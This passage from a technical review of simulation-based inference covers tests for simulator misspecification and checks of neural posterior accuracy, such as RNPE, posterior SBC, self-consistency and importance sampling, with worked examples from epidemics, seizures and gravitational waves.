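Chatha and colleagues applied their test to a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha, in which 273 of 284 islanders fell ill and 92 had two attacks. They compared six explanations for the second attacks with a baseline model in which reinfection is impossible. The daily series of 59 values was too long for the flow, so they averaged it over three-day windows to get 20. After correction for seven tests, the p-value was 0.15 for the baseline and 0.09 for the least plausible of the six explanations, so the test rejected none of the models at the 5% level. It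 failed to reject the baseline, which the second attacks contradict, because counts of cases over time do not record who fell ill twice.

The Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' densities, was more informative. It favoured two explanations, a delay before immunity develops and a mutation of the virus, and gave strong evidence against the baseline. But a Bayes factor only compares models, so even the best of the seven may give overconfident intervals.

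Training NEE usually took less than two minutes on a laptop. Its main limitation is high-dimensional data, as the influenza series showed. It also assumes continuous data, so counts need added noise. The training loss heavily penalises densities that are too low, so the flow may overestimate the density far from the simulations. Chatha and colleagues point out that this would make the test less likely to detect a wrong simulator, although the false-alarm rate would remain correct.

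### The measures on the normal example

In the normal example, the wide prior on θ gives the sample mean m a standard deviation of 5 across simulations, compared with only 0.07 for the sample standard deviation s. The extra noise (σ = 1) raises s far above its simulated range but leaves the distribution of m almost unchanged.

The table applies the measures to m alone, to s alone, and to both together. "Scaled" means each summary is divided by its standard deviation across simulations. The Mahalanobis distance already includes scaling, so its last entry uses ordinary distance instead. The energy and sliced Wasserstein distances compare 20 real data sets with 20 simulated ones.

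| Measure | m alone | s alone | Both, scaled | Both, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one data set: chance of alarm | 5% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |
| Log density, one data set: chance of alarm | 5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Energy distance, relative to its noise | 0 | about 100 | about 80 | 0.2 |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance, relative to its average when there is no flaw | 0 | about 150 | about 70 | 0.03 |
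| C2ST: best possible accuracy | 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The choice of summary matters much more than the choice of measure. All the measures detect the misspecification when s is the only summary, but none is useful when m is the only summary. With s alone, Mahalanobis distance and log density need only one data set to detect it.

Without scaling, the wide prior keeps every measure based on ordinary distance from detecting the flaw. Even at σ = 2, where s is 17 standard deviations too high, the chance of an alarm from one data set is only 5.2%. The shift in s adds about 1.5 to the squared distance, but the threshold is 96, and nearly all of that comes from m. Log density is unaffected by units, and a good classifier learns the scale. But a classifier that relies on ordinary distances, such as nearest-neighbour, would have the same difficulty.

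Scaling cannot help when the flaw affects m itself. An instrument that reads 0.5 too high moves m by a tenth of its simulated standard deviation. Detecting that shift with 80% power would take about 785 data sets. Even then, a detected shift could equally mean that the centre of the prior is off by 0.5.

### Raw data, fixed summaries or learned summaries

Raw data keep all the evidence of misspecification that the measurements can provide, but a test has to find it among many irrelevant dimensions. Density estimation often fails in so many dimensions, as it did for the 59-day influenza series. Raw data also differ from simulations in many harmless ways. Suppose the laboratory rounds its measurements to two decimals and the simulator does not. A classifier could separate the two with 100% accuracy from the digits alone, even though rounding moves the mean by at most 0.005, a twentieth of the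 posterior's standard deviation.

C2ST is particularly prone to such alarms because its accuracy reflects how reliably the samples can be told apart, however small the difference. If every dimension is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best possible accuracy is 55% with one dimension, 89% with 100 independent dimensions and over 99.9% with 1,000. Bischoff and colleagues found an accuracy of 100% for each of two models of handwritten digits, although one was visibly better. The sliced Wasserstein distance depends on how far the data have to move, so it would be at most 0.005 in the rounding example. That makes it less sensitive to trivial differences, but a small movement can still matter if it shifts the estimate of θ, as the instrument error does.

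If the user suspects that an alarm has a harmless cause, such as rounding in the observed data, they can add that cause to the simulator and repeat the test. If the alarm stops, the added cause explains it.

Fixed summaries reduce the number of irrelevant dimensions and let the user target a suspected flaw. Deistler and colleagues describe a tradition of choosing summaries that the simulator is expected to reproduce well. This choice protects the network from inputs unlike its training data, but it also removes the evidence that the simulator is wrong. The user should therefore test more summaries than the network uses.

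Learned summaries show whether the inference network is extrapolating, so they are the natural choice for detecting approximation error. They are less suited to detecting model error, because the summary network is trained to keep what is informative about θ under the simulator, and not necessarily anything else.

Deistler and colleagues suggest first plotting the simulated data against the real observation and then estimating p(x), both of which can be done before training the posterior network. For high-dimensional data, they suggest checking the learned summaries instead. Anyone who runs several tests should allow for the extra false alarms. Five independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 23% of the time, and running each at the 1% level reduces this to about 5%.

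### A limit on every comparison of data

All these measures compare the distribution of real data with that of simulated data. Two processes can produce the same distribution of data but relate the data to θ differently, and none of these measures can detect that difference, even with unlimited data.

Let the prior be θ ~ N(0, 1), and let both the simulator and reality draw θ from it. Each θ produces one measurement x:

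$$\text{simulator: } x=\theta+e,\quad \mathrm{var}(e)=1;\qquad \text{reality: } x=0.5\,\theta+e,\quad \mathrm{var}(e)=1.75 .$$

The variance of x is 1 + 1 = 2 under the simulator and 0.25 + 1.75 = 2 in reality. Both distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, so x ~ N(0, 2) in each case.

Any test on x uses only real measurements, simulations and perhaps random numbers. Because the real measurements have exactly the same distribution as simulated ones, the test result has the same distribution as it would with a correct simulator, and the chance of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate. This holds for any discrepancy measure on x, including those computed on summaries, which are functions of x. *OASIS* (2026), which fits simulators by minimising MMD, notes that with a suitable kernel a zero MMD implies equal distributions of the observed data, and no discrepancy on x can establish more than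 that.

The intervals are nevertheless wrong. The model posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), so its 95% interval is x/2 ± 1.386. In reality, the error of its centre is

$$\theta-\tfrac{x}{2}=0.75\,\theta-0.5\,e ,$$

which has variance 0.5625 + 0.4375 = 1. The interval covers θ with probability 2Φ(1.386) − 1, or 83%. An estimator that reproduces the model posterior perfectly would pass SBC and every test in this section, and its 95% intervals would still miss the true parameter 17% of the time.

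Coverage can be lower or higher than the nominal level. If reality is x = aθ + e with var(e) = 2 − a², then x ~ N(0, 2) for every a between −√2 and √2, so the data alone cannot determine a. The variance of the estimation error is 1.5 − a, and coverage ranges from 58% near a = −√2 to nearly 100% near a = √2.

Repeated measurements at the same θ can break this tie. Their variance around their own mean does not depend on θ and should be 1 under the simulator, but it is 1.75 in reality. With 50 independent measurements at one unknown θ, a two-sided test of the variance at the 5% level detects the flaw about 81% of the time. The test must use the measurements together, because each one alone still follows N(0, 2). Repeated measurements do not fix the interval's coverage, which falls to 39% if the user computes the model posterior from all 50.

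Other ties remain however many repeats are taken. If the real data follow x = −θ + e with var(e) = 1, the variance within each group is 1, as in the simulator, and the group means also have the same distribution as in the simulator because the prior is symmetric around zero. No test on x can detect the reversed sign, even though with 50 measurements the 95% interval covers θ only 11% of the time. Detecting it requires information about θ itself, such as labelled real data or an experiment that changes θ in a known direction.

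### Matching the measure to the suspected error

The table is for users who can compute the listed summaries for both real and simulated data. Where it gives a range, the number needed depends on the size of the flaw.

| Suspected error | Measure | Real data sets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level within a data set | Mahalanobis distance on a summary of spread, such as the SD | 1 |
| Correlated measurements | Mahalanobis distance on the correlation between successive values | 1 |
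| Atypical data when simulations form several clusters or a curve | Log density, for instance with NEE, on about 20 numbers or fewer | 1 |
| Shift in the average of a few summaries | Mahalanobis distance of the average | a few to hundreds |
| Wrong spread across data sets | Energy distance on scaled summaries, or MMD with a moderate width | tens |
| Small differences across many summaries | Sliced Wasserstein distance on scaled summaries | tens to hundreds |
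| Complicated difference of unknown form | C2ST, with a check for harmless causes | about a hundred or more |
| Wrong relation between θ and the data, but the right distribution of single measurements | Variance within groups of repeated measurements | 1 with about 50 repeats, if the noise level is also wrong |
| Constant instrument error under a wide prior, or a reversed sign | None on x alone | labelled data required |

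## Finding which features of the data the simulator gets wrong

The measures above work best when the user already suspects a particular error. More often, a test rejects the simulator but the user does not know why. The remedy depends on the cause, so the next step is to find which features of the data the simulator gets wrong.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check runs the simulator again at the parameters the network inferred:

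1. Draw parameters from q(θ|x_o), where x_o is the real data set.
2. Run the simulator once at each draw to get replicated data sets.
3. Choose a statistic, such as the height of an epidemic's peak, and compute it for the real data and for every replicate.
4. Find where the real value falls among the replicated ones. If nearly all the replicates lie on one side of it, the check fails for that statistic.

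Unlike SBC, the check uses the real observation. It also gives a separate result for each statistic. But Dax and colleagues point out that a check can fail either because the simulator cannot produce such data or because the network inferred the wrong parameters. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, therefore calls these checks "mixed tests".

The table shows the check applied to the normal example with 100 measurements, using the sample mean and SD as statistics. In the last three rows, the simulator is correct and the error comes from the network.

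| Fault | Coverage of 95% interval | Check on mean | Check on SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra noise, σ = 1 | 83% | passes | fails |
| Correlated values | 84% | passes | passes |
| Instrument reads 0.5 high | 0.1% | passes | passes |
| Network's centre 0.5 too high | 0.1% | fails | passes |
| Network's posterior half the right width | 67% | passes | passes |
| Network returns the prior | 95% | passes | passes |

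The parameter θ controls the mean, so a network that fits θ correctly produces replicates centred on the observed mean. A mismatch in the mean therefore suggests an error in the network. Changing θ does not affect the SD, so a mismatch in the SD suggests an error in the simulator. In a complicated simulator, most statistics depend on some parameter, so it is harder to tell whether the network or the simulator caused a mismatch.

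Two of the passes are due to the choice of statistics. Using the correlation between successive values as a statistic would reveal the correlated data, because the observed value of about 0.33 is more than three standard deviations from the simulated average of zero. The faulty instrument would pass with any statistic.

The check is also insensitive to the posterior's width. The replicated means vary because θ and the 100 simulated measurements both vary, so halving the posterior's width reduces their standard deviation only from 0.14 to 0.11, and the observed mean stays in the middle. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

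When a check fails, several comparisons help to show whether the problem lies in the inference or in the model. Kühmichel and colleagues run the same check on simulated validation data, where a failure must come from the estimator. Even if the check passes there, the network may still extrapolate badly on the real data. The user can also search the training simulations for runs that match the real data on all the chosen statistics at once. If such runs exist but the posterior draws do not reproduce the match, the inference is the likely cause. If no such runs exist, the likely cause is the simulator or the range of the prior.

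Another option is to improve the inference and repeat the check. Li and Tang did this with 100 radio measurements, each a series of 801 values, and a four-parameter simulator known to be misspecified. They refined the network's posterior with a version of ABC that uses MCMC, which markedly improved the fit to the observed series. So part of the original misfit came from the inference rather than the simulator.

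Thiele also recommends removing part of the data and checking whether the posterior changes as expected, ideally by comparing the change with what happens on simulated data. The same approach can show at which scales a model is wrong. In a cosmological example described by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the evidence for a model dropped sharply once the data included finer structure, so the model was failing at small scales.

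*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a failed check can leave the user with limited guidance on building a better model.

### An error model for each summary

Robust neural posterior estimation (RNPE), which Ward and colleagues introduced, estimates which summaries are wrong before it infers θ. It assumes that the simulator would have produced summaries x, but that some error turned them into the observed summaries y:

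$$p(\theta,x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Ward and colleagues first rescale every summary to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across simulations. Each summary j then has an indicator z_j, which is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability:

$$y_j\mid x_j,z_j\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal N(x_j,\,0.01^2) & \text{if } z_j=0,\\[2pt] \mathrm{Cauchy}(x_j,\,0.25) & \text{if } z_j=1.\end{cases}$$

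If z_j = 0, the simulator must match the observed summary almost exactly. If z_j = 1, the summary contains an error. Half of the Cauchy distribution lies within 0.25 of its centre, but its heavy tails also allow very large errors. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator and compute the summaries. Ward and colleagues used 50,000 simulations.
2. Train an ordinary NPE network q(θ|x).
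3. Train a normalizing flow q(x) on the summaries alone, as neural evidence estimation does.
4. Use MCMC to draw x̃ and z together, with probability proportional to p(y|x,z)p(z)q(x). The x̃ are "denoised" versions of the observed summaries.
5. For each x̃, draw one θ from q(θ|x̃).

The fraction of draws with z_j = 1 estimates the probability that summary j is wrong. Since the prior probability is 0.5, a higher value is evidence of an error and a lower value is evidence against one.

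The draws of θ come from an average of many posteriors:

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\int p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx .$$

The network receives only summaries that are plausible under q(x), so it extrapolates much less than it would on y. If the denoised versions vary in a way that matters for θ, the average of their posteriors is wider than any single one.

In the normal example with real variance 2, Ward and colleagues report an error probability of 0.43 for the sample mean and 0.94 for the sample variance, which correctly identifies the variance as the feature the simulator gets wrong. The simulator reproduces the mean well, and 0.43 is close to the minimum for such a summary. If a summary is Gaussian across simulations and independent of the others, an exact calculation never gives less than about 0.45, even when the observed value is exactly average, because a match is weak evidence when the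 simulator could have matched almost any value. If the other summaries are correct and predict this one to within a tenth of its standard deviation, the minimum falls to 0.22.

The variance value is lower than expected. In a typical data set of this kind, the sample variance is about seven simulated standard deviations too high, which gives an exact probability above 0.999. Either the example was unusually mild or the flow overestimated the density far from its training data, which is also a weakness of neural evidence estimation.

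The normal example also shows how much the assumed error size matters. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 5 across simulations, so a rescaled error of 0.25 is 1.25 in the original units, about 12 times the posterior's standard deviation. For a data set near the centre of the prior, the exact 95% RNPE interval is roughly ±3, although ±0.28 would be enough. The 50% interval covers the real mean 73% of the time, compared with 37% for the model posterior. Robustness greatly reduces precision here, and most of that loss depends on the width of the prior instead of the real noise. Later methods, such as the one in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), learn the error model instead of fixing it in advance.

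### Results on the epidemic and other tasks

In the epidemic task, where 5% of weekend cases are counted on Monday instead, RNPE gave most of the six summaries an error probability below 0.5. The clear exception was the correlation between successive days, which was much lower in the altered data than in the simulations. Simulated epidemic curves are smooth, so this correlation is always close to 1, and small weekly jumps are enough to move it outside its usual range.

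The indicator identifies the symptom but not its cause, so a researcher would still have to look at the daily counts to find the weekly pattern and connect it with reporting delays. The result narrows the search, since the researcher doesn't have to explain the total size or timing of the outbreak.

RNPE's posterior for β and γ was also much narrower than NPE's in this example. Denoising moved the correlation back into the range covered by the network's training data, so the network could use the other five summaries properly.

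Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 altered data sets for each of four tasks. They included noisy NPE, which adds the same errors to the simulated summaries before training an ordinary network. The table gives the mean squared error of the posterior means, with each parameter scaled to have prior variance 1. Always guessing the prior mean would give an error of about 1.

| Task | Parameter | NPE | Noisy NPE | RNPE |
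|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal example, variance 2 | mean | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ten means, extra noise | average of ten | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Epidemic | infection rate β | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Epidemic | recovery rate γ | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Cancer cells | cell rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Cancer cells | parent rate | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Cancer cells | daughter rate | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

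A 5% change in weekend counts made NPE's estimate of the infection rate worse than a guess from the prior. RNPE reduced the error by a factor of eight. For the daughter rate in the cancer model, however, every method did worse than the prior mean, so identifying a faulty summary does not guarantee a usable estimate.

The error of 0.02 in the normal example also looks better than it is. In the original units, the typical error is about 0.7, five times the scatter of the sample mean. A user who learned from RNPE that the variance was wrong would get better estimates by training on the mean alone, though the intervals would still be overconfident.

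With ten means, NPE scores the same as the exact model posterior would, and the best possible score is 0.67. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from model error. The exact model posterior's joint 95% region would contain the true parameters only 73% of the time.

RNPE and noisy NPE had more conservative coverage than NPE across the tasks. When Ward and colleagues removed the alterations, NPE was calibrated and RNPE was slightly conservative. A user whose error probabilities are all low could therefore return to the ordinary NPE network without further training.

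In the task with ten means, RNPE could not locate the simulator's flaw. The extra noise affected every summary a little, and the summaries were not correlated, so the error probabilities gave little evidence about whether any particular summary was misspecified. The error model is best suited to flaws that affect only a few summaries.

Sometimes it is clear from the data that the simulator gets a summary wrong, but not which one. For example, two summaries may be nearly equal in every simulation but differ widely in the real data, and changing either one would remove the mismatch. Each summary's error probability then looks inconclusive on its own, but the joint draws of the indicators rarely have z₁ = z₂ = 0. It therefore helps to check combinations of indicators as well as individual ones.

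Ward and colleagues prefer hand-made summaries for finding what the simulator gets wrong, because when a learned summary is flagged as misspecified, it is often unclear what that means. Their method also needs a separate MCMC run for each new data set, so it is not amortized, as Khoo and colleagues note.

### Tests for local distortions

RNPE can find errors only in summaries that the user has chosen. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, instead test the data for many specific distortions, such as an unexplained bump at one point in a time series. They create each alternative by running the simulator and adding the distortion:

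$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,n^{(i)},\qquad \varepsilon\sim U(-b,b).$$

The vector n^(i) gives the distortion's shape and position, and ε its size. The best statistic for detecting distortion i compares the probability of the data with and without it:

$$t_i(x)=2\ln\frac{p(x\mid \text{distortion } i)}{p(x)} .$$

Neither probability is available, so Anau Montel and colleagues train a network in one of two ways. It can learn to classify simulations as distorted or undistorted, in which case its output gives t_i, or it can estimate ε and the uncertainty σ_i of that estimate. With Gaussian noise and enough data, t_i is approximately (ε̂_i/σ_i)² plus a constant. The classifier needs fewer assumptions, but estimating ε also shows how large the distortion is in the units of the data.

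When the network estimates ε, its training can adjust the range b automatically. In the paper's example, b is five times the learned uncertainty, so that training focuses on distortions that are neither hidden by noise nor obvious.

In the example, the simulator produces a series of 100 values from a sine wave with unknown phase, slope and offset, plus noise with variance 1. Anau Montel and colleagues tested for bumps 5, 21 or 61 values wide at each of the 100 positions, which gives 300 local tests. They also summed the local statistics for each width, which gives three aggregated tests.

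Local and aggregated tests detect different flaws. Suppose the signal in a series of 100 values is known, and a flat bump raises 21 neighbouring values by one noise standard deviation each. No single value looks unusual, but a test for a bump of this shape and position finds a deviation of √21, or 4.6, standard deviations. The sum of squared deviations over the whole series rises by only 1.5 times its own standard deviation. If instead all 100 values are off by 0.7 noise standard deviations in random directions, that sum rises by 3.5 times its standard deviation, even though each shift is too small to stand out on its own.

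When the data contained one bump spanning 21 values, the trained test with the correct width and position gave the smallest p-value. The aggregated tests identified the correct width when the data contained many small bumps of this kind.

### Correcting for the number of tests

With 303 tests at the 5% level, a correct simulator produces about 15 false alarms on average. Anau Montel and colleagues combine the results into one global p-value:

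1. Simulate many data sets without distortions and calculate all 303 p-values for each.
2. Keep the smallest p-value from each data set.
3. Calculate the fraction of these minima that are at least as small as the smallest p-value from the real data.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 303 tests, the smallest p-value must therefore be 0.00017 or less for significance at the 5% level. This is too strict when the tests overlap, as tests for bumps at neighbouring positions do. The simulated minima account for the overlap, but the method needs enough simulations to estimate very small p-values. Of 100,000 simulated data sets, only about 17 would have a p-value below 0.00017 on a given test.

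A small global p-value shows that something is wrong, but naming the faulty part is a further claim that needs its own error control. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the risk of naming a part wrongly for models that predict medical outcomes. When the model was correct, testing separate groups of features without error control still wrongly identified a faulty part in 16–18% of external data sets. With the method of Anau Montel and colleagues, a cautious user would name a location only if its own p-value is among the lowest 5% of the simulated minima.

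Anau Montel and colleagues also applied their tests to GW150914, the first gravitational wave recorded by LIGO. They searched 102 time steps from the Hanford detector for distortions spanning one or eleven steps. They found no significant anomaly, with global p-values of a few tenths, and different ways of filtering the data gave consistent results. They drew the simulation parameters from a posterior already fitted to the event. They say that this slightly exaggerates distortions that resemble a change in the parameters, and that users should generally draw from the prior instead.

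The tests cover only the distortions that the user has thought to simulate. For example, a bump search might not detect correlated noise. The network also needs one output for every distortion, so wider searches take more compute.

### An audit of seizure recordings

In *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of features can determine the outcome of auditing a brain model on real data. They examined Epileptor, a simulator of epileptic seizures, using recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 56 patients, with one seizure per patient. They used 70% of the patients to adjust the simulated signal strength, background and measurement noise, and tested the simulator on the rest.

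The audit has two parts. The support check measures how far each recording is from its nearest simulations and compares this with the same distance for other simulated data. The predictive check reruns the simulator with the parameters of those nearest simulations and new noise, then tests whether the results still resemble the recording. It works like a posterior predictive check but uses no posterior network, so a badly trained posterior cannot cause a failure. The table gives p-values averaged over ten runs.

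| Features compared | Support check | Predictive check |
|---|---|---|
| 64 principal components of the waveform | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 64 learned summaries | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 15 hand-made seizure features | about 0.0005 | about 0.0005 |

The simulator seemed to fit when checked only on the principal components, the combinations of values that account for most of the variation in the waveforms. It clearly failed on the seizure features, which include the transition into the seizure, slow waves and the envelope of the signal. The p-value for these features was 0.0005, the smallest that the 2,000 simulated comparisons could give. A Bonferroni correction for four checks raises it to 0.002, which is still strong evidence of a mismatch.

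Tests on simulated data did not reveal this problem. With learned summaries, the estimates explained about 95% of the variation in one of the model's drive parameters. Across all the quantities Cai and colleagues estimated, the coverage of the 90% intervals was off by 5 to 11 percentage points on average. They concluded that these results hold only within the simulator and do not justify inferences about individual patients.

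A controlled test also confirmed the effect of the choice of features. The data had eight features, of which the summary kept two, and the flaw shifted three of the others by 1.6 standard deviations. Over 200 repetitions, checks on all eight features detected the flaw every time, while checks on the summary detected it 7% of the time, hardly more than their false-alarm rate.

The audit found no mismatch in any set of features for a model of the brain's response to unexpected sounds. This pass is weaker evidence than the Epileptor failure because it is based on recordings from about 12 people.

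The audit tests the 15 seizure features together, so it does not identify which of them the simulator gets wrong. Testing each feature separately would require a p-value below 0.0033 under the Bonferroni correction, and with only about 17 test patients, these tests could easily miss moderate errors in single features.

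## Checking the posterior at the real observation without known parameters

After checking the simulator for errors, a user must still decide whether to trust the network's posterior for the real data x_o. The true parameters are unknown, so the user cannot count how often the posterior's intervals contain them. Several checks do not require the true parameters, but most compare the network's posterior with the model posterior, so they do not test for model error.

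| Check | What it needs | Error it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior SBC | a network that accepts old and new data together | approximation error near x_o |
| Self-consistency, importance weights | a computable likelihood and a network density | approximation error at x_o |
| Slower reference sampler | a computable likelihood, or many simulations near x_o | approximation error at x_o |
| Ensemble disagreement | several trained networks | the part of approximation error that differs between networks |
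| Recalibration by simulation | simulations only | average approximation error on simulated data |
| Prediction of held-out real data | real data to spare | both errors, if they affect the predictions |
| Altered simulator | a specific suspected error | both errors, for that suspicion |

### Posterior SBC

Ordinary SBC averages over the whole prior, so it can miss an error that occurs only near the real data. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, repeat the test around the real observation by treating the fitted posterior as a new prior:

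1. Draw θ′ from q(θ|x_o).
2. Run the simulator at θ′ to get a new data set x′.
3. Draw L values from the posterior given both data sets, q(θ|x_o, x′).
4. Find the rank of θ′ among these values.
5. Repeat many times and test whether the ranks are uniform.

If the posteriors are exact, θ′ and the L values are draws from the same distribution given x_o and x′, so every rank is equally likely.

Step 3 needs a network that can accept more data than the real data set contains. For repeated measurements, the user can train the network on data sets of varying size. A network built for a single time series would have to accept two series. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest fitting the first posterior to only part of the real data if doubling the data changes the posterior too much.

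Their first case study used MCMC on a model with 50 groups of five observations. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways, which are easier or harder to sample depending on the data. Ordinary SBC with 500 repetitions showed no problem with either version. Posterior SBC showed that one version was miscalibrated when the observed groups differed a lot and the other when they differed little.

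In the second case, a predator–prey model of hare and lynx pelts collected between 1900 and 1920, ordinary SBC indicated a calibration problem, but posterior SBC indicated good calibration around the historical data. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 repetitions, partly because the prior allowed parameter combinations that gave unrealistic populations and difficult posteriors. Posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions.

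The third case is the most relevant to NPE. Säilynoja and colleagues trained an amortized network for each of two models that combine decisions, reaction times and brain recordings, and applied both networks to two real data sets. Both passed ordinary SBC at the original data size and at twice that size. In posterior SBC, the first network had minor problems on one real data set and none on the other. The second network was badly miscalibrated on both data sets for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see. Such a test takes only seconds with an amortized network.

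Säilynoja and colleagues suggest refining the second model with a focus on that parameter. The failure shows only that the network's posteriors near the real data are inconsistent with each other, which better training might fix. A wrong model with an exact posterior would have passed, because step 2 takes its new data from the same simulator. In the normal example with real variance 5, the exact posterior is overconfident but passes.

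Posterior SBC can also understate approximation error. Suppose a network's posteriors always have half the correct width. Its 95% intervals then cover the mean 67% of the time when the simulator is correct, but in posterior SBC they appear to cover it 78% of the time, because the starting values θ′ are too concentrated as well.

The understatement is worse for the slightly flawed network described earlier, whose centre rises by 0.2 for each unit of SD above 1. At real variance 5, its centre is 0.25 too high, or 2.5 posterior standard deviations. Adding 100 simulated values lowers the combined SD from 2.24 to about 1.74, so the second posterior is shifted by 0.15. Because the values θ′ are already too high, a shift of 0.12 would make the ranks perfectly uniform. The ranks reflect only the difference between these two shifts, about a third of the second posterior's standard deviation. With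 500 repetitions, the user would detect a bias but think it much smaller than it is.

The check cannot detect an error that is fully consistent between the two posteriors. Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely for a biased method, but it can happen, for example, if the user mistakenly trains the network with the wrong prior. The network then updates correctly from that prior, so its ranks are uniform. Ordinary SBC with the intended prior would reveal the mistake.

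### The self-consistency identity

Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(x_o)=\frac{p(x_o\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x_o)} .$$

The left-hand side does not contain θ, so the ratio on the right must be the same for every θ. If q(θ|x_o) replaces the exact posterior and the ratio varies, the network has an approximation error. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, measure this with the variance of the logarithm:

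$$V=\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log p(x_o\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log q(\theta\mid x_o)\big].$$

They use V mainly as a training loss, but a user can also calculate it for a finished network. This requires values of the likelihood and the network's density, but not the true parameters.

If x = θ + e, where θ and e are independent standard normals, and the observed value is x = 4, the exact posterior is N(2, 1/2). The log of likelihood times prior is then −(θ−2)², ignoring additive constants here and below. If the network returns the narrower N(2, 1/8), log q is −4(θ−2)² and the log ratio is 3(θ−2)². When θ is drawn from q, (θ−2)² has variance 2/64, so the variance of the log ratio is V = 9 × 2/64, or about 0.28. If the network returned the exact posterior, the log ratio would be constant and V would be zero.

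V also depends on the distribution from which θ is drawn. Mishra and colleagues name the prior and the network's own posterior as natural choices, and use the network's posterior in their experiments.

| Network's posterior at x = 4 | V, θ from the network | V, θ from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1/2), exact | 0 | 0 |
| N(2, 1/8), too narrow | 0.28 | 162 |
| N(2, 2), too wide | 4.5 | 10 |
| N(2.5, 1/2), shifted | 0.5 | 1 |

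With the network's own draws, a posterior with the right centre can never have V above 0.5 here, however narrow it is, because the draws do not include the values of θ that it wrongly excludes. Networks do produce posteriors that are far too narrow in practice. Mishra and colleagues trained NPE on a ten-dimensional version of this problem, and its posterior shrank to almost zero width when every measurement was near 2. The simulator produces data at least that far from its average about 3% of the time. Users worried about overconfidence should therefore draw θ from a distribution wider than q.

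A missing peak is even harder to detect from the network's own draws. For the ball that lands at 13 metres, a network might return only the low-angle peak, with exactly the right shape. The ratio is then constant over all its draws and V is zero, although the network gives the high angles no probability.

For most simulators the likelihood cannot be computed, so the user would have to learn it with a second network. Mishra and colleagues point out that V is zero for any learned likelihood and posterior that are consistent under Bayes' theorem, even if both are wrong. An extreme case is a constant likelihood paired with a posterior equal to the prior.

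Extrapolation can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose neither network was trained on values above 3, and both give the same output for x = 4 as for x = 3. The learned posterior is then N(1.5, 1/2), which matches what the learned likelihood implies, so V is zero. But the posterior's centre is 0.5 too low, and V would be 0.5 with the true likelihood. If the two networks extrapolate differently, V is positive but does not show which one is wrong. With a learned likelihood, a high V is therefore informative, but a low V is only weak evidence that the posterior is accurate, especially if both networks were trained on the same simulations.

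### Importance weights and reference samplers

The same ratio can correct the posterior as well as test it. Importance sampling gives each of n draws from the network the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p(x_o\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid x_o)},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The n weighted draws approximate the model posterior. The effective sample size n_eff is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as these n draws. The sample efficiency is n_eff/n, which is 100% when all the weights are equal.

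*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this to 42 signals from merging black holes, for which the likelihood can be computed. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with another that takes more computation. On a recording that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal, the efficiency fell to about 0.001%.

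Small errors in many parameters can lower the efficiency to 11%. If the network has the right widths but misplaces the centre of each of 14 independent parameters by 0.4 posterior standard deviations, the efficiency is e^(−14×0.16), or 11%. Each of the network's 95% intervals still contains 93% of the model posterior's probability.

A low efficiency does not imply a wrong simulator either. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) tests a newer network on signals from the simulator itself. The median efficiency was 26.9% with one detector and 3.3% with three, since more detectors give narrower posteriors that are harder to learn. On 48 real events the median was 4.2%, and leaving out events affected by misspecification raised it only to 5.2%. An appropriate baseline for the efficiency at x_o is therefore the efficiency on simulated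 data with similarly narrow posteriors.

With enough draws, the weights can correct even a poor posterior. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports a case with an efficiency of 0.2%, where a million draws gave an effective sample size of about 2,000. Weighting reduced the divergence between the mass posterior and a standard sampler's result from 0.355 to about 0.01 bits.

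High efficiency can be misleading when the posterior is too narrow. For N(2, 1/8) in the example above, the weights have infinite variance, so the efficiency tends to zero as the number of draws grows. But with 1,000 draws it would typically be about 25%, because few draws reach the region where the weights are large. A missing peak is worse still, because the weights could all be equal, which would give an efficiency of 100%. Dax, Green and colleagues argue that NPE's training loss discourages such gaps, because it heavily penalises a network that gives almost no probability to the true parameters. However, that loss is computed only on simulated data, so it does little to prevent gaps at an observation unlike the simulations.

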